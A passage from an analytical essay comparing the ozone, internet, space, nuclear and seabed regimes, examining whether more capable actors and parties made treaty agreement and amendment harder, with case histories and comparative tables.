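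Each amendment also set an earliest date on which it could take effect. The first four did not have enough ratifications in time and took effect 90 days after the twentieth. The Kigali Amendment received its twentieth ratification on 17 November 2017, according to the dates in the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025), but could not take effect until the date in its text, more than a year later. The 27 months between its adoption and entry into force are therefore almost no guide to how willing governments were to ratify.

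The amendments would have taken much longer to enter into force under a rule based on a share of the parties. The Vienna Convention for the ozone layer requires two-thirds of a protocol's parties to ratify an amendment unless the protocol provides otherwise. The UN Treaty Collection's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists the ratification dates for the Copenhagen amendment. Canada's ratification was the twentieth, in March 1994, but the amendment did not reach two-thirds of the parties until about April 2001, more than eight years after its adoption. The Kigali amendment reached two-thirds in May 2022, five years and seven months after its adoption.

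A threshold set as a share of the parties would have delayed the regime by years, as such thresholds did for the amendments to the 1960 ship safety convention and to the IAEA's statute. But the Kigali Amendment reached two-thirds of the parties faster than the Copenhagen Amendment did, despite starting with more than twice as many parties, which is evidence against the view that more members mean slower ratification.

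Universal ratification takes much longer. The last party ratified the Copenhagen amendment in October 2012, almost twenty years after its adoption. For Kigali, 169 of 198 parties had ratified by November 2025 and 176 a year later, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The 176 are 89 per cent of parties after ten years, compared with just over three-quarters for Copenhagen after the same time. The 22 parties that have not ratified include Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine, but no large producer of HFCs.

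The dates when the main producers joined matter more than the date of entry into force. The Kigali amendment entered into force with 65 ratifications, none of them from China, India, Russia or the United States. Russia ratified in 2020, China and India in 2021, and the United States in 2022. China and India were quicker than with the Copenhagen amendment, which they did not join until 2003, while the United States was much slower than the 15 months it took to join Copenhagen. A low ratification threshold lets willing states start early, and it works here because they can expect the others to follow. Without that expectation, an amendment in force among 20 small consumers would achieve very little.

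### Seven years of argument over HFCs

Agreeing on the text of the Kigali amendment was much harder than bringing it into force. Micronesia and Mauritius first proposed controls on HFCs in 2009. India, China, Brazil and several Gulf states objected that HFCs do not destroy ozone and so belonged in the climate negotiations, and for years these opponents blocked formal negotiations on the proposals. The parties could have adopted an amendment by a two-thirds vote, but it would have bound only those that ratified it. Outvoting the countries where HFC use was growing fastest would therefore have achieved little.

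The parties finally agreed in Kigali after an all-night session, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). They did so by giving countries different schedules. Industrial countries started cutting HFCs in 2019. Most developing countries, including China, had to freeze their use in 2024, while India, Pakistan, Iran and the Gulf states, among others, have until 2028. The changes to the trade rules will not apply until 2033 (UN Treaty Collection).

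The resistance during those seven years came from perhaps a dozen of the 197 parties, several of which made HFCs or expected to need a great deal of air conditioning. These governments would have resisted in a smaller forum too, and a forum without them would have missed most of the expected growth in HFC use. By then, American producers had patented replacements for HFCs and supported controls, much as DuPont had supported controls on CFCs in 1986.

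### Hidden CFC-11

The treaty's controls depend on governments knowing who makes the chemicals. Production of CFC-11 should have been close to zero after 2010. But Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

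Campaigners found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese government inspected factories and seized illegal stocks, and by 2019 emissions had fallen most of the way back to their earlier level.

As this episode shows, the number of capable actors depends on the rule. The producers that mattered for a gradual cut were a few large companies known to their governments, but those that matter for a complete ban include anyone with the equipment to make a chemical that industry has known how to make since the 1930s. The parties dealt with this case without amendments or punishment, but they needed one government's cooperation and a network of monitoring stations that happened to be downwind.

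### The meeting of November 2026

The parties met in Kigali again from 2 to 7 November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat reported that they adopted 22 decisions and agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years. The previous three-year total was just under $1 billion. In July, the treaty's expert panel estimated the need at $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion. The United States called the panel's scenarios "maximalist", and Australia said the last round had far exceeded what developing countries needed.

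The parties could not agree on new monitoring stations, although the CFC-11 episode had shown how useful they are and although reported emissions of another gas, HFC-23, still do not match atmospheric measurements. Possible host countries worried about legal liability and control of their data, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The parties also failed to agree on stronger measures against illegal trade.

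Some of the trouble comes from the size and variety of the membership. Central Asian states want recognition within the Eastern European regional group, and a dispute over that group's seat on the compliance committee delayed the 2025 meeting. But the parties can act against a member. In 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs, the first such suspension under the Protocol.

Nitrous oxide may be a better test of the claim about numbers. In July 2026 Lesotho asked for a scientific assessment of the gas, which it described as the last ozone-depleting substance outside the Protocol's controls, and then withdrew the proposal. People release nitrous oxide mainly by fertilising soil, so almost every country and many millions of farmers are capable actors. The same parties, with the same voting rules, have controlled chemicals made in a few factories but not nitrous oxide. The number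 of emitters is probably not the only reason, since farmers have no simple substitute for nitrogen fertiliser, but it seems unlikely that any one company could influence controls on nitrous oxide as DuPont did those on CFCs.

### The figures in 1987 and 2026

The industry figures compare CFCs in 1987 with HFCs now, because the treaty has ended nearly all legal CFC production. The counts of producing states and of today's firms are rough estimates. Chinese companies make most of the world's HFCs under quotas from a single government, so the number of independent actors has grown less than the number of firms.

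| | 1987 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States making the main controlled chemicals | About 20 (CFCs) | About a dozen (HFCs) |
| Firms making them | At least 13, fewer than 6 of them large | Probably a few dozen, most of them Chinese |
| Parties to the Protocol | 0 (46 states adopted it) | 198 |
| Time taken to agree on a major text | 6 years, from the first talks to the Protocol | 7 years, for the Kigali amendment |
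| Amendments to the Protocol | None | 5, plus adjustments at 7 meetings |

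## The internet: standards each network adopts for itself

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten a limit on a chemical for all 198 members at once. Nobody can impose a change on the whole internet in this way, because it consists of tens of thousands of separately owned networks. These networks can exchange data because they all use the Internet Protocol (IP), a technical standard for addressing and passing on packets. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the standard, but no treaty obliges networks to use it, and each operator decides whether to install it. Contracts cover most other matters, such as who may register a name ending in .org.

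Most of the capable actors are firms, including telephone companies, cloud providers and makers of software and equipment. A change to the rules takes effect only as they install it.

### A deadline that one funder could enforce

In the early 1980s the main network was the ARPANET, which the US Defense Department paid for. It linked a few hundred computers at universities, military sites and research companies. The computers communicated using a standard called NCP, which worked only inside the ARPANET. The department's research agency, ARPA, wanted to join the ARPANET to radio and satellite networks, and a new pair of protocols called TCP/IP made that possible.

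*NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) called for a complete switch from NCP to TCP by 1 January 1983. Each organisation had to convert its own computers, starting by 1 January 1982. In the meantime, many computers would run both protocols, and relay machines would pass traffic between the two. The Internet Society (2016), a non-profit that supports the IETF, reports that the Defense Department made TCP/IP its official standard in March 1982 and that any computer that missed the deadline would lose access to the network. ARPA made the threat believable by switching NCP off for a day in mid-1982 and for two days that autumn.

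The plan and later progress reports suggest that the conversion from NCP to TCP/IP lasted from early 1982 to mid-1983, according to Bärwolff (2009) in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, a message to a mailing list on internet history. Engineers nevertheless remember 1 January 1983 as a "flag day", on which everyone changed at once. Organisations that were late explained their reasons to Postel or his colleagues, who usually gave them until spring before cutting them off, according to a history from Hochschule Offenburg, a German university.

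The small number of computers helped, since a few people could deal with each late organisation individually. But ARPA's control over access probably mattered more. An organisation that disliked the new protocol could not keep using the old one, because ARPA was going to turn it off.

### Thirty years of IPv6

IPv4, the version of IP that the ARPANET adopted, has room for about 4.3 billion addresses. That was plenty for a few hundred computers, but by the early 1990s engineers could see that the addresses would run out. The IETF published a successor, IPv6, in December 1995 and a revised version in December 1998. IPv6 addresses are 128 bits long instead of 32, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them.

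Ford (2026), in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, reports that 50.10 per cent of Google's users reached it over IPv6 on 28 March 2026, the first time the share had passed half. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), published by APNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, calls this a significant milestone but stresses that adoption is uneven. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, attributed the figure to people watching YouTube and noted that IPv6 made up only about 10 per cent of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle, where networks swap data.

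Google counts users, many of them on mobile phones, while the Seattle exchange counts traffic in one place. Large video companies often connect directly to internet providers and bypass exchanges, so the Seattle figure may be too low for the internet as a whole. Google's may be too high. On either measure, networks still need IPv4 almost 31 years after the IETF published IPv6.

The internet's independent networks, called autonomous systems, each set their own policy for routing traffic. Their number has grown from a little over 4,000 in 1998, when the IETF revised IPv6, to more than 75,000 now.

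The delay came from poor incentives as well as the number of networks. A computer that has only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. An early adopter therefore had to run both protocols, and paid for equipment, testing and training without reaching anyone it could not already reach.

Suppose that running IPv6 costs a network 3 a year, and that the network would gain 10 a year if every other network also ran it, or a proportionate share of that if only some did. When a tenth of the others have adopted it, the network would gain only 1, so it waits. It breaks even at three-tenths, and beyond that point adoption should spread without further help. The difficulty is reaching that point. In the participation game described earlier, by contrast, a country prefers to stay out once enough others have joined.

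More than 30% of Google's users have IPv6, but the rest have not rushed to adopt it, so the example is incomplete. Adopters keep IPv4 running to reach everyone else, so the others lose almost nothing by waiting. ARPA solved this problem in 1983 by turning off the old protocol, but no one can turn off IPv4 for everyone. Networks that run short of IPv4 addresses can also put many customers behind one shared address or buy addresses from other networks, as many have done since the central stock ran out in February 2011.

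Adoption has therefore gone furthest where it solved a problem for the adopter. Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile operator that launched in 2016, needed addresses for hundreds of millions of customers when new IPv4 addresses were scarce. It built its network on IPv6, and India is now one of the countries that use IPv6 most. A critical group of large operators can move many users to IPv6, but it cannot complete the transition, because other networks have a reason to keep both protocols as long as any network uses only IPv4.

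It is hard to tell how much of the contrast with 1983 comes from the number of networks, because the single funder disappeared as the networks multiplied. QUIC, a newer protocol that speeds up web connections, is a useful test case. Google wrote it and could install it at both ends of a connection, because the company owned a popular browser and some of the most visited websites. It began doing so in 2013, and by 2017 its engineers estimated that QUIC carried 7 per cent of internet traffic. The IETF published its own version in 2021. The internet had tens of thousands of networks by then, but most of them only had to let the packets through. Adoption seems to depend on how many actors have to do something before a change is useful to anyone.

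### Rough consensus and slower standards

The IETF first met in January 1986, with 21 people. Attendance peaked at about 2,800 in December 2000, fell by about half over the next few years, and has mostly stayed between 1,000 and 1,500 since. The IETF has no formal membership. Anyone can join its email discussions for free, but attending a meeting in person usually costs several hundred dollars. David Kristol, who helped write the standard for web cookies, explains in *HTTP Cookies* (2001) that participants by custom speak for themselves, even if their employers care a great deal about the result.

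A proposal begins as an Internet-Draft, which a working group discusses and revises. A steering group of senior engineers then reviews it. If they approve, an editor publishes it in the RFC ("request for comments") series, which contains the internet's standards. A published RFC never changes, so the IETF amends a standard by publishing a new RFC that updates or replaces the old one. Operators who prefer the old one can keep using it.

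The IETF decides by "rough consensus and running code", as Rajiv Shah and Jay Kesan describe in *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies* (2001). "Running code" means that engineers trust proposals that somebody has already made to work. "Rough consensus" means that the chair of a working group judges whether the group has properly answered the objections, rather than counting votes. Pete Resnick argued in a 2014 IETF document that a hundred people in favour and five against may fall short of rough consensus if nobody has answered the five's objections, while five in favour and a hundred against may be enough if the hundred have only repeated a point that the group has already dealt with.

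No participant therefore holds a veto, whereas each new member of the UN space committee adds one. But a larger group can raise more objections, and someone has to answer them. If the number of participants matters here, the effect should be delay.

Standards now take much longer to produce. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin et al., 2021) analysed 8,711 RFCs and 2.4 million emails. The median time from first draft to publication rose from about 470 days in 2001 to about 1,170 in 2020. Meeting attendance was lower in 2020 than in 2001, so growing attendance can't be the main cause. RFCs also went through more drafts and were more likely to change earlier RFCs. A new protocol has to work with everything that networks have already installed, which increases every year.

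Timothy Simcoe studied an earlier slowdown, between 1993 and 2003, in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012). Attendance and the commercial stakes both grew for most of that period. Simcoe used email addresses to estimate how much of each working group's discussion came from companies, then compared RFCs meant as standards with RFCs that only give information, which need less agreement. Where companies were more involved, the standards took longer relative to the informational RFCs.

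Simcoe attributes the slowdown in standards to companies fighting over choices that would favour one firm's products over another's. If the number of participants had been the cause, the informational documents should have slowed down too, since they came from the same crowded organisation. Standards may also have become more complicated faster than the informational documents did, which would weaken this comparison. Still, Simcoe's explanation agrees with Koremenos and colleagues' case studies, in which disputes over who gets what mattered more than how many states were involved.

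### How the United States gave up its contract

Every name and address on the internet has to be unique, so somebody must keep the master lists. Postel did much of this work himself, under US government contracts, until his death in 1998. That year a new non-profit company in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), took over. It worked under a contract with the Commerce Department, which also approved each change to the top-level list of domains such as .com and .fr. Other governments objected for years to one state having this role.

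In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would let its contract with ICANN expire if the people who used ICANN's services could agree on a replacement arrangement that was not run by governments.

A long list of groups then had to agree, although only a few could have stopped the handover:

- Three groups of users each wrote a plan for their part of the work: the domain-name organisations, the five regional address registries and the IETF.
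- A committee of 30 people combined the three plans, while another group wrote new rules for holding ICANN's board to account.
- ICANN's own advisory bodies reviewed the accountability rules. One of them represents governments, which could not agree to endorse the whole package but did not object to sending it on.
- ICANN's board sent everything to the Commerce Department in March 2016, and the department approved it in June.

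The US Congress had no formal vote on the plan, but it had barred the department from spending money on the handover until 30 September 2016. Senator Ted Cruz led a failed attempt to extend the ban. Four American states then sued to stop the handover. A federal judge in Texas turned them down on the last day, and the contract expired that night.

An affiliate of ICANN now maintains the lists. The address registries and the IETF have their own agreements with ICANN and can move the work to another operator if ICANN serves them badly. This gives them leverage over ICANN that most parties to a treaty lack over the treaty's secretariat.

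The handover negotiations took two and a half years and involved hundreds of people, but no other government had to ratify anything, and only the United States, which proposed the change, could block it. This seems to explain the success better than the number of participants does. Fiona Alexander, who managed the handover for the US government, argues in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (2026) that it undercut the accusation that Washington controlled the internet. She is not a neutral judge, however, and Russia and China continued to seek a larger role for governments after 2016.

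### Two versions of one treaty

At a 1988 conference in Melbourne, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adopted a treaty called the International Telecommunication Regulations. It sets general principles for connecting telephone networks across borders and sharing the income from international calls, but says little about the internet. State monopolies ran most telephone networks at the time, so governments could speak for nearly all the capable actors.

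By 2012, private companies carried most of the traffic under commercial contracts. The ITU held a conference in Dubai that December to update the regulations. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted governments to have more say over the internet, while the United States and its allies wanted to keep the internet out of the treaty.

The ITU's leaders had promised to proceed by consensus, but on the second-to-last evening Iran called for a vote on a passage about states' right of access to telecommunication services. Delegates approved the passage by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The American delegation said it could not sign, and Britain and Canada also refused. The next day, 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign did so.

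The 2012 text now applies between states that accepted it, and the 1988 text applies everywhere else. If all 89 signatories had ratified and no other state had joined, the 2012 text would have governed 3,916 of the 10,296 pairs among the 144 states, or 38 per cent. Most of the large internet companies of the time were based in states that refused to sign, although China signed.

Numbers mattered in Dubai mainly because they let one side win a vote. A conference of twenty states with the same two main camps would probably have split as well. The majority could adopt a text but could not bind the minority, and the networks did not need the treaty to operate.

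The ITU has convened three expert groups on the regulations since 2016. The latest met six times between October 2023 and January 2026. The ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) records that some members saw no practical problem in having two versions, while others thought that it made the regulations less useful and damaged the ITU's image. Members also disagreed about whether anybody uses the regulations. One group of members surveyed the operators in its region and found none that used them. Another group of members, including Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, found operators that cite the regulations in their contracts.

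Members proposed four ways to proceed, from ending the discussion to holding another conference like the one in Dubai, and agreed on none of them. The regional body for Russia and its neighbours wants the conference, arguing that states with no interest in the treaty should not prevent the others from improving it. The argument has legal support, since the Vienna Convention lets willing parties amend a treaty among themselves. But the result would probably be a third version that the same countries ignore.

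### December 2025 and November 2026

The UN General Assembly has dealt with the role of governments separately, through a process that began with summits in 2003 and 2005. It adopted the outcome text of the twenty-year review by consensus on 17 December 2025, according to Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025). The text reaffirmed the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers and civil society groups help to govern the internet alongside governments. It also made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, according to Gahnberg's *From Commitments to Practice* (2026). The forum is an annual discussion meeting and cannot make binding decisions.

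That may be why the forum was easier to agree on. Nobody opposed making it permanent, according to an analysis on CircleID, an internet-policy website, but governments argued over money and their own role, as they had in 2005.

The ITU's members met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026 for the conference they hold every four years. Beforehand, the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) warned that a new treaty conference could repeat the split of 2012. Two days before the opening, a group of African states proposed changing how the ITU reviews the regulations, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Other proposals would have ended the reviews.

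Of the ITU's 194 members, 179 attended and 158 signed the final documents, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement what members had decided about the regulations, and only authorised users can read the provisional text. The agreements the ITU did publicise avoid the old dispute. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists several of them, including protection for submarine cables, radio frequencies for lunar exploration and support for international AI standards.

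Alexander thinks that open fights over internet governance are fading. The results of both meetings are consistent with that, but they could also mean that governments still disagree about the treaty and have learned to agree on everything else.

### The figures in 1983 and 2026

The number of networks is the best measure here of how many actors are capable, though a small share of networks carry most of the traffic. The typical time for an IETF document is based on informational RFCs as well as standards.

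| | 1983 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent networks | The ARPANET and a few others | More than 75,000 |
| Countries connected | A few | Nearly all |
| Actors able to impose a new basic protocol | 1 (the US Defense Department) | None |
| Member states of the ITU | About 160 | 194 |
| Parties to a treaty on internet standards | None | None |
| Time taken to agree on a major text | 7 years, from the first paper on TCP to the 1981 standards | More than 3 years for a typical IETF document (in 2020) |
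| Time taken to adopt the basic protocol | Under 2 years from the plan, for TCP/IP | 31 years and unfinished, for IPv6 |
| Amendments to the telecommunication regulations | None (first adopted in 1988) | 1, in 2012, which 89 states signed at the conference |

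## Did agreement and amendment get harder as numbers grew?

The five regimes only partly support the idea that agreement gets harder as more actors acquire a technology. The table below compares their figures. "States at the table" are those that took part in writing the main text, and the veto row counts the states that can block a change on their own today.

| | Outer space | Nuclear weapons | Deep seabed | Ozone layer | Internet |
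|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors at creation | 3 states | 5 states | 8 groups from 11 states | About 20 states, at least 13 firms | 1 funder, a few networks |
| Capable actors, late 2026 | 11 states, more than a dozen firms | 9 states | 21 contractors, about 20 states | About a dozen states, a few dozen firms | More than 75,000 networks |
| States at the table | 28 | 17 | 160 | 46 | None |
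| Parties, late 2026 | 116 | 191 | About 170 | 198 | None |
| Years from first negotiation to adoption | About 5 | About 3 | 15 | 6 | 7 |
| Amendments in force | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | No treaty to amend |
| States with a veto, late 2026 | 110, in the space committee | About 33 to 35 | 36, on the mining code | None | None |
| How the rules changed | Voluntary guidelines, accords, national laws | Separate protocols, suppliers' rules | One implementing agreement | Adjustments and amendments | New standards that networks may adopt |

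The 110 vetoes in space apply only to what the committee adopts. A majority of the parties can amend the Outer Space Treaty itself.

### Creation

The number of capable actors did not predict how long the first agreement took. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, with five nuclear-armed states, took less time than the space treaty, with three launching states. The Montreal Protocol took six years with about twenty producing states, while the seabed treaty took fifteen years with eleven states backing the likely miners. The internet's basic protocol took seven years, even though it had a single funder.

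The number of negotiating states tracks the length of negotiations better. The four treaties involved 17, 28, 46 and 160 states and took about three, five, six and fifteen years, so the two rankings match exactly. Four treaties can be ranked in 24 ways, so a match like this would occur by chance about once in 24 tries. That is not strong evidence, since one could have tried several other counts. The match also disappears if the space negotiation is dated from the 1966 drafts instead of the legal work of 1962, because it then took only seven months. And the seabed conference had to settle all of ocean law, which would have taken a long time even with half as many delegations.

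The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty make a better test because they dealt with the same technology. In 1946 one state had the bomb and the UN commission had twelve members. By 1968 five states had the bomb, 17 had negotiated the treaty in Geneva, and 124 sat in the General Assembly. The plan failed and the treaty succeeded, even though all these numbers had grown. Rivalry doesn't explain the difference either, because the United States and the Soviet Union were adversaries both times, and each could have blocked the agreement by refusing it.

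Agreement now required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up less. The Baruch Plan would have made the Soviet Union abandon its bomb project, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty let both powers keep their weapons and required most of the sacrifices from states that had none. The pattern of refusals fits this explanation. India, Israel and Pakistan, which had some of the strongest reasons to want a bomb, never joined, while many states under American protection gave up little by signing.

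The claim that agreement gets harder as numbers grow fits later agreements somewhat better. The space committee needed nine years to agree on voluntary guidelines, and the proposed treaty to end production of material for nuclear bombs still has no text after 33 years. The spread of nuclear technology is a direct cause of the second delay, because Pakistan would have had no reason to block the talks before it had an arsenal. But one newcomer with a veto and a grievance was enough to block them. In the ozone regime, where new producers joined in return for money and extra time, the agreement on HFCs took seven years, about as long as the original Protocol.

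Agreements did not reliably become harder to create as the number of capable actors grew. They became harder to create when a newly capable state stood to lose from an agreement and could stop the others from going ahead.

### Amendment

States have never amended the Outer Space Treaty, even when only five of them could launch satellites, or the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even when its parties included only three nuclear-armed states. The record on space and nuclear weapons therefore does not show that amendment got harder as numbers grew. The rules still changed, by the routes in the last row of the table. Krisch's *The Dynamics of International Law Redux* describes the same pattern across international law, where the formal thresholds for change are high but the law changes often and quickly in many fields.

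Where larger numbers clearly delayed amendments, the cause was the number of parties, and it mattered only because the threshold for entry into force rose with membership. Amendments to the IAEA's statute need acceptance by two-thirds of its members. The first three took about one, three and five years to enter into force, and the fourth is still not in force after 27. Amendments to the Montreal Protocol needed only 20 ratifications, and each took about two years although membership more than tripled. Nearly all countries eventually joined them. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2025) lists 197 parties to each of the first three Montreal amendments.

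The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties and the space committee has 110 members, yet the Protocol is the one that changes its rules. The number of capable states is about the same in each field, with eleven launching satellites and roughly a dozen making HFCs. China and the United States are also leading powers in both. China ratified the HFC amendment in 2021 and the United States in 2022, but in 2026 they were on opposite sides of the committee's dispute over the words "developing countries". If their rivalry were enough to block agreement, it should have blocked the HFC amendment too.

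Two differences remain. The space committee can act only by consensus, while the parties to the Protocol can vote. The Protocol also pays poorer countries to comply, restricts trade with countries that have not joined, and created a market for substitutes that the largest chemical producers wanted to sell. Satellite operators get no comparable reward for accepting stricter rules.

It is hard to say which difference matters more, but the argument over HFCs points towards money, since the right to vote did not end it and later deadlines for the objectors did. On the other hand, the parties could not have tightened the CFC limits so quickly if each change had needed ratification. A space agreement on equally generous terms would still have to go through every parliament. (The pair is also not quite even, since the Protocol's parties meet to run their own treaty and the committee's members do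 not.)

The two seabed texts are more direct evidence against the simple claim that agreement gets harder as numbers grow. The original took fifteen years and the revision took four, even though there were more states by then. The obvious explanation is that the stakes were lower, but the Cold War ended during the same few years, so weaker rivalry could also have made the revision faster.

Companies now want to mine, but the Council, which still has 36 members, has not agreed on a mining code. The main dispute is over environmental damage, and it does not split countries along great-power lines. Higher stakes seem to have made agreement hard again although the number of actors has changed little, but this is limited evidence.

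The number of vetoes explains amendments better than the number of capable actors does, though still only partly. The one treaty with amendments in force is also the one in which no state has a veto. The Outer Space Treaty's amendment clause gives no state a veto, but in practice each of the main launching states can stop an amendment. Every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group has a veto, yet the group still tightened its rules when it had 27 members and made an exception for India when it had 45.

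The distribution of costs and benefits fits all three pairs, partly because it is the most flexible of the four explanations. Whenever states agree, one can say afterwards that the terms must have suited them. The explanation is useful only where evidence of the costs predates the outcome. Such evidence exists for DuPont, which expected in 1986 to sell substitutes at several times the price of CFCs, and for metal prices, which had collapsed before the seabed talks began in 1990. For the Baruch Plan, the evidence about what Stalin would have accepted is much weaker.

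### Two hundred environmental treaties

Larger samples avoid some of these problems, though they measure something narrower. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, counted the ratifications that 211 global environmental treaties and protocols had received by 2006, allowing for how long each had been open. They recorded whether each text had features such as numerical targets, monitoring or aid, then estimated how ratifications varied with each feature, holding the others constant.

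| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant effect |
| Enforcement | No significant effect |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Aid for all parties | 79% more |
| Aid for developing countries | About 7.5 times as many |
| Subject is a shared global resource | 45% fewer |

On these estimates, a treaty with both specific targets and aid for developing countries would attract about five times as many ratifications as one with neither. This fits the ozone record, in which India and China joined after being offered money. Bernauer and colleagues also tested whether treaties that decide by unanimity attract more members, since joining one carries less risk of being outvoted, but found no significant effect. If that holds more widely, negotiators who accept the drawbacks of consensus in order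 to attract members may not need to.

The estimate for aid is probably too high. Negotiators tend to offer aid in treaties that need poorer countries, and those are often the treaties that most countries would join anyway. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not correct for this, and add that the number of countries negotiating may shape what a treaty contains. Their yes-or-no coding is also coarse. It treats the two treaties as identical on targets, monitoring, aid and dispute settlement, so it cannot explain why states could keep tightening the Montreal Protocol but had to rewrite part of the Law of the Sea Convention. The sample leaves out amendments and negotiations that never produced a treaty.

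### Fewer new treaties since 2000

States are writing fewer new multilateral treaties. Since 2000, they have deposited an average of fewer than two a year with the UN Secretary-General, far below the pace of the previous five decades. This count excludes amendments and protocols. The United States joined 105 multilateral treaties in the 1990s and 62 in the following decade, its lowest total since the 1960s.

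Growth in the number of states cannot easily explain the slowdown in treaty-making since 2000. States kept producing treaties as United Nations membership grew from 51 in 1946 to 124 in 1968 and 189 in 2000. Only four more states have joined since then.

Treaty-making may instead have declined because states had already covered the easier subjects. Kravik (2021), in *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making*, finds some evidence of that but puts more weight on the inability of the traditional great powers to agree on new binding rules, and links that inability to the declining influence of the United States and its allies. States may also have moved their rule-making elsewhere. Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014), in *When Structures Become Shackles*, argue that informal arrangements with new participants are increasingly replacing formal law in fields such as finance, health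 and internet regulation. If so, the treaty count exaggerates the decline in cooperation, just as counting amendments understates how much the space and nuclear rules have changed.

Kravik, who works on treaty law for the Norwegian foreign ministry, also gives three reasons why the law of the sea kept developing when other fields stalled. States broadly accept its basic rules, it spreads rights and duties fairly evenly, and its negotiators have avoided permanent forums that decide only by consensus. Events since 2021 support the third reason fairly well. States adopted the agreement on high-seas biodiversity in 2023, at a conference that could have voted if consensus had failed. The mining code, which the Seabed Authority's Council must adopt by consensus, is still unfinished. The subjects differ, though, and far more money is at stake in the mining code.

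### Gridlock

The best-known general explanation for these failures treats the number of states as one cause among several. Hale, Held and Young (2013), in *Gridlock*, argue that postwar cooperation worked so well that it created the conditions for its own failure. Peace and open trade made more countries rich and tied them more closely together. This increased the need for cooperation and made it harder to achieve. They identify four causes:

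- More countries now matter, and their interests differ more.
- Old institutions protect the states that designed them, as the Security Council does with its five permanent vetoes.
- The problems reach deeper into domestic life. Negotiators once cut tariffs, but now they argue over food safety and environmental standards.
- Many overlapping organisations share responsibility, so states can pick the forum that suits them and nobody has to solve the whole problem.

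Hale and colleagues accept Olson's point that larger groups are harder to organise, but think diverging interests are probably more important. They note that in 1960 the leading economies were the United States, western Europe and Japan, and the richest had a little over twice the income per person of the poorest. By 2010 the leading economies included China, India and Brazil, and the ratio was about 50 to 1. Governments of countries with such different incomes want different things from a treaty on patents or emissions, even if only six are negotiating.

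The five regimes contain examples of each cause. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a veto to the states that had nuclear weapons first, and companies that want to mine the seabed can choose between the Authority and American law. But a theory with four causes, any of which may be enough, can explain almost any failure and is less useful for predicting when states will succeed. The parties agreed on the HFC amendment even though all four causes were present. There were nearly 200 of them with very unequal incomes, the institution was old, the problem was difficult, and the climate talks were a rival forum.

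Kahler (2018), in *Global Governance*, uses that amendment and another case to argue that outcomes vary by subject. In December 2015 the World Trade Organization's Doha round of trade talks collapsed after a stalemate between industrial and emerging economies. In the same month nearly all the world's governments adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change. Both negotiations involved a similar number of states and much the same leading governments, including China, India and Brazil. But in Paris each country set its own contribution, while a trade deal required countries to exchange concessions. That made agreement easier to reach in Paris, though the result was weaker in the sense that no country had to promise more than it chose to.

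Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, returns to large forums and is more critical of them. Many governments insist on large forums because they do not want a few powerful states to decide for everyone, but the forums' reliance on consensus has led to delay and deadlock. Kahler regards this as a long-standing weakness that did not threaten the system by itself, and sees a greater danger in nationalist leaders in China, Russia and the United States, who treat international institutions as constraints and have fewer officials around them to object.

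Two examples in Kahler's 2026 paper suggest that the number of countries involved may matter little. Governments could complete the recent pandemic treaty only after the United States left the talks. Almost every other country stayed, and the text was weaker than many had expected. At the 2025 climate conference, about 80 countries supported a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but a group led by Saudi Arabia and Russia blocked it. The supporters later met in Colombia and agreed to go ahead on their own. Leaving out the objectors made agreement possible in both cases, but the three largest emitters, China, India and the United States, did not attend the Colombia meeting.

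### The limits of five cases

Nearly all the possible explanations for the record grew together between 1967 and 2026: the number of states, the number of capable actors in most of these regimes, the complexity of the agenda and the economic weight of countries outside the West. With five cases, one cannot separate their effects by looking at when agreement slowed down. Two cases help because some of these trends diverged. In the ozone regime, the number of parties grew while the number of producing states probably fell, and the rules kept changing. In the seabed talks of the early 1990s, the number of states grew while the stakes fell, and agreement came quickly. Both cases suggest that the number of parties was not the main obstacle, but neither shows what would happen if the number of capable actors grew and the stakes stayed high.

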